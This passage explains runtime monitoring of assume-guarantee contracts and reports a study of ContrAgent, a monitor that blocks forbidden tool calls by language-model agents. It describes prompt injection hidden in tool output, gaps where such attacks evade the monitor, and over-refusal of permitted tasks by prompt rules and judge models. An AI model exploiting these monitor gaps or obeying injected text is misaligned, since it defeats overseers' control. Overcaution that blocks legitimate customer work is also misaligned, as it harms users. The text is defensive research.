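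A task automaton can monitor a safety assumption about observable labels. The agent at the central intersection already receives its neighbours' labels, so it could switch to a fixed timetable as soon as one of those labels changes to "more than 20 cars". The record also shows which component broke its promise first.

Other assumptions are harder to monitor. No finite record can refute "the queue will clear at some time". A single failure does not refute "the neighbour succeeds 99 per cent of the time", though five failures in a hundred independent runs would have a probability of only 0.3 per cent if that assumption were true. Certificates can also be monitored, which is the subject of *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026).

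### Contracts on the tool calls of language-model agents

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) applied such monitors to language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a database or a payment service. The paper's system, ContrAgent, treats the sequence of tool calls as the agent's behaviour. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's surroundings, such as "the policy service supplies valid authorizations", and a guarantee about its calls, such as "no refund before approval, and none above the authorized limit".

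ContrAgent translates the assumption and the guarantee into separate automata. Before a tool runs, a monitor checks whether the proposed call would permanently violate the contract. If so, it blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can try something else. The monitor reports a broken assumption separately from a broken guarantee. A requirement with no deadline, such as "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation", stays open until the session ends, and then counts as violated if the confirmation is missing.

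The same contracts can also be used to grade recorded sessions, but the final grade uses the plain implication from assumption to guarantee. An agent that pays an unapproved refund is therefore excused if the policy service sends an invalid authorization later in the session. Abadi and Lamport removed this weakness with their stricter reading of contracts. The live monitor avoids this weakness by stopping the refund when the agent proposes it.

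Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, some of which the written rules forbid. The agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives averages over the seven fields:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
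| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the rules in the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. ContrAgent's verdict doesn't depend on the model, but the share of permitted tasks completed fell to 68 per cent. These are observed rates, and they depend on contracts that a language model drafted and people reviewed.

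A second test used recorded attacks in which text hidden in one tool's output was meant to make the agent misuse another tool. Across 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks would have cut the success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. Most of the remaining attacks involved no malicious tool call, so the monitor had nothing to block. Contracts derived from the attacks brought the rate down to 1.7 per cent, but Xiao and colleagues tested them on the same attacks, so this figure doesn't show how well they would work against new attacks.

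ContrAgent resembles a shield but gives a weaker guarantee. It has no model of the environment to work backwards from, and it blocks a call only when the record already rules out every continuation that would satisfy the contract. It would allow a refund even if the mail service were down and the required confirmation could not be sent.

The system also supervises runs without training the agent, so a blocked call changes only what the language model does next in that session. For future work on training, Xiao and colleagues propose compiling the contracts into reward machines, so that a language model could be rewarded for keeping its promises. They also plan to divide contracts among several agents. The present system checks each contract separately and proves nothing about a team.
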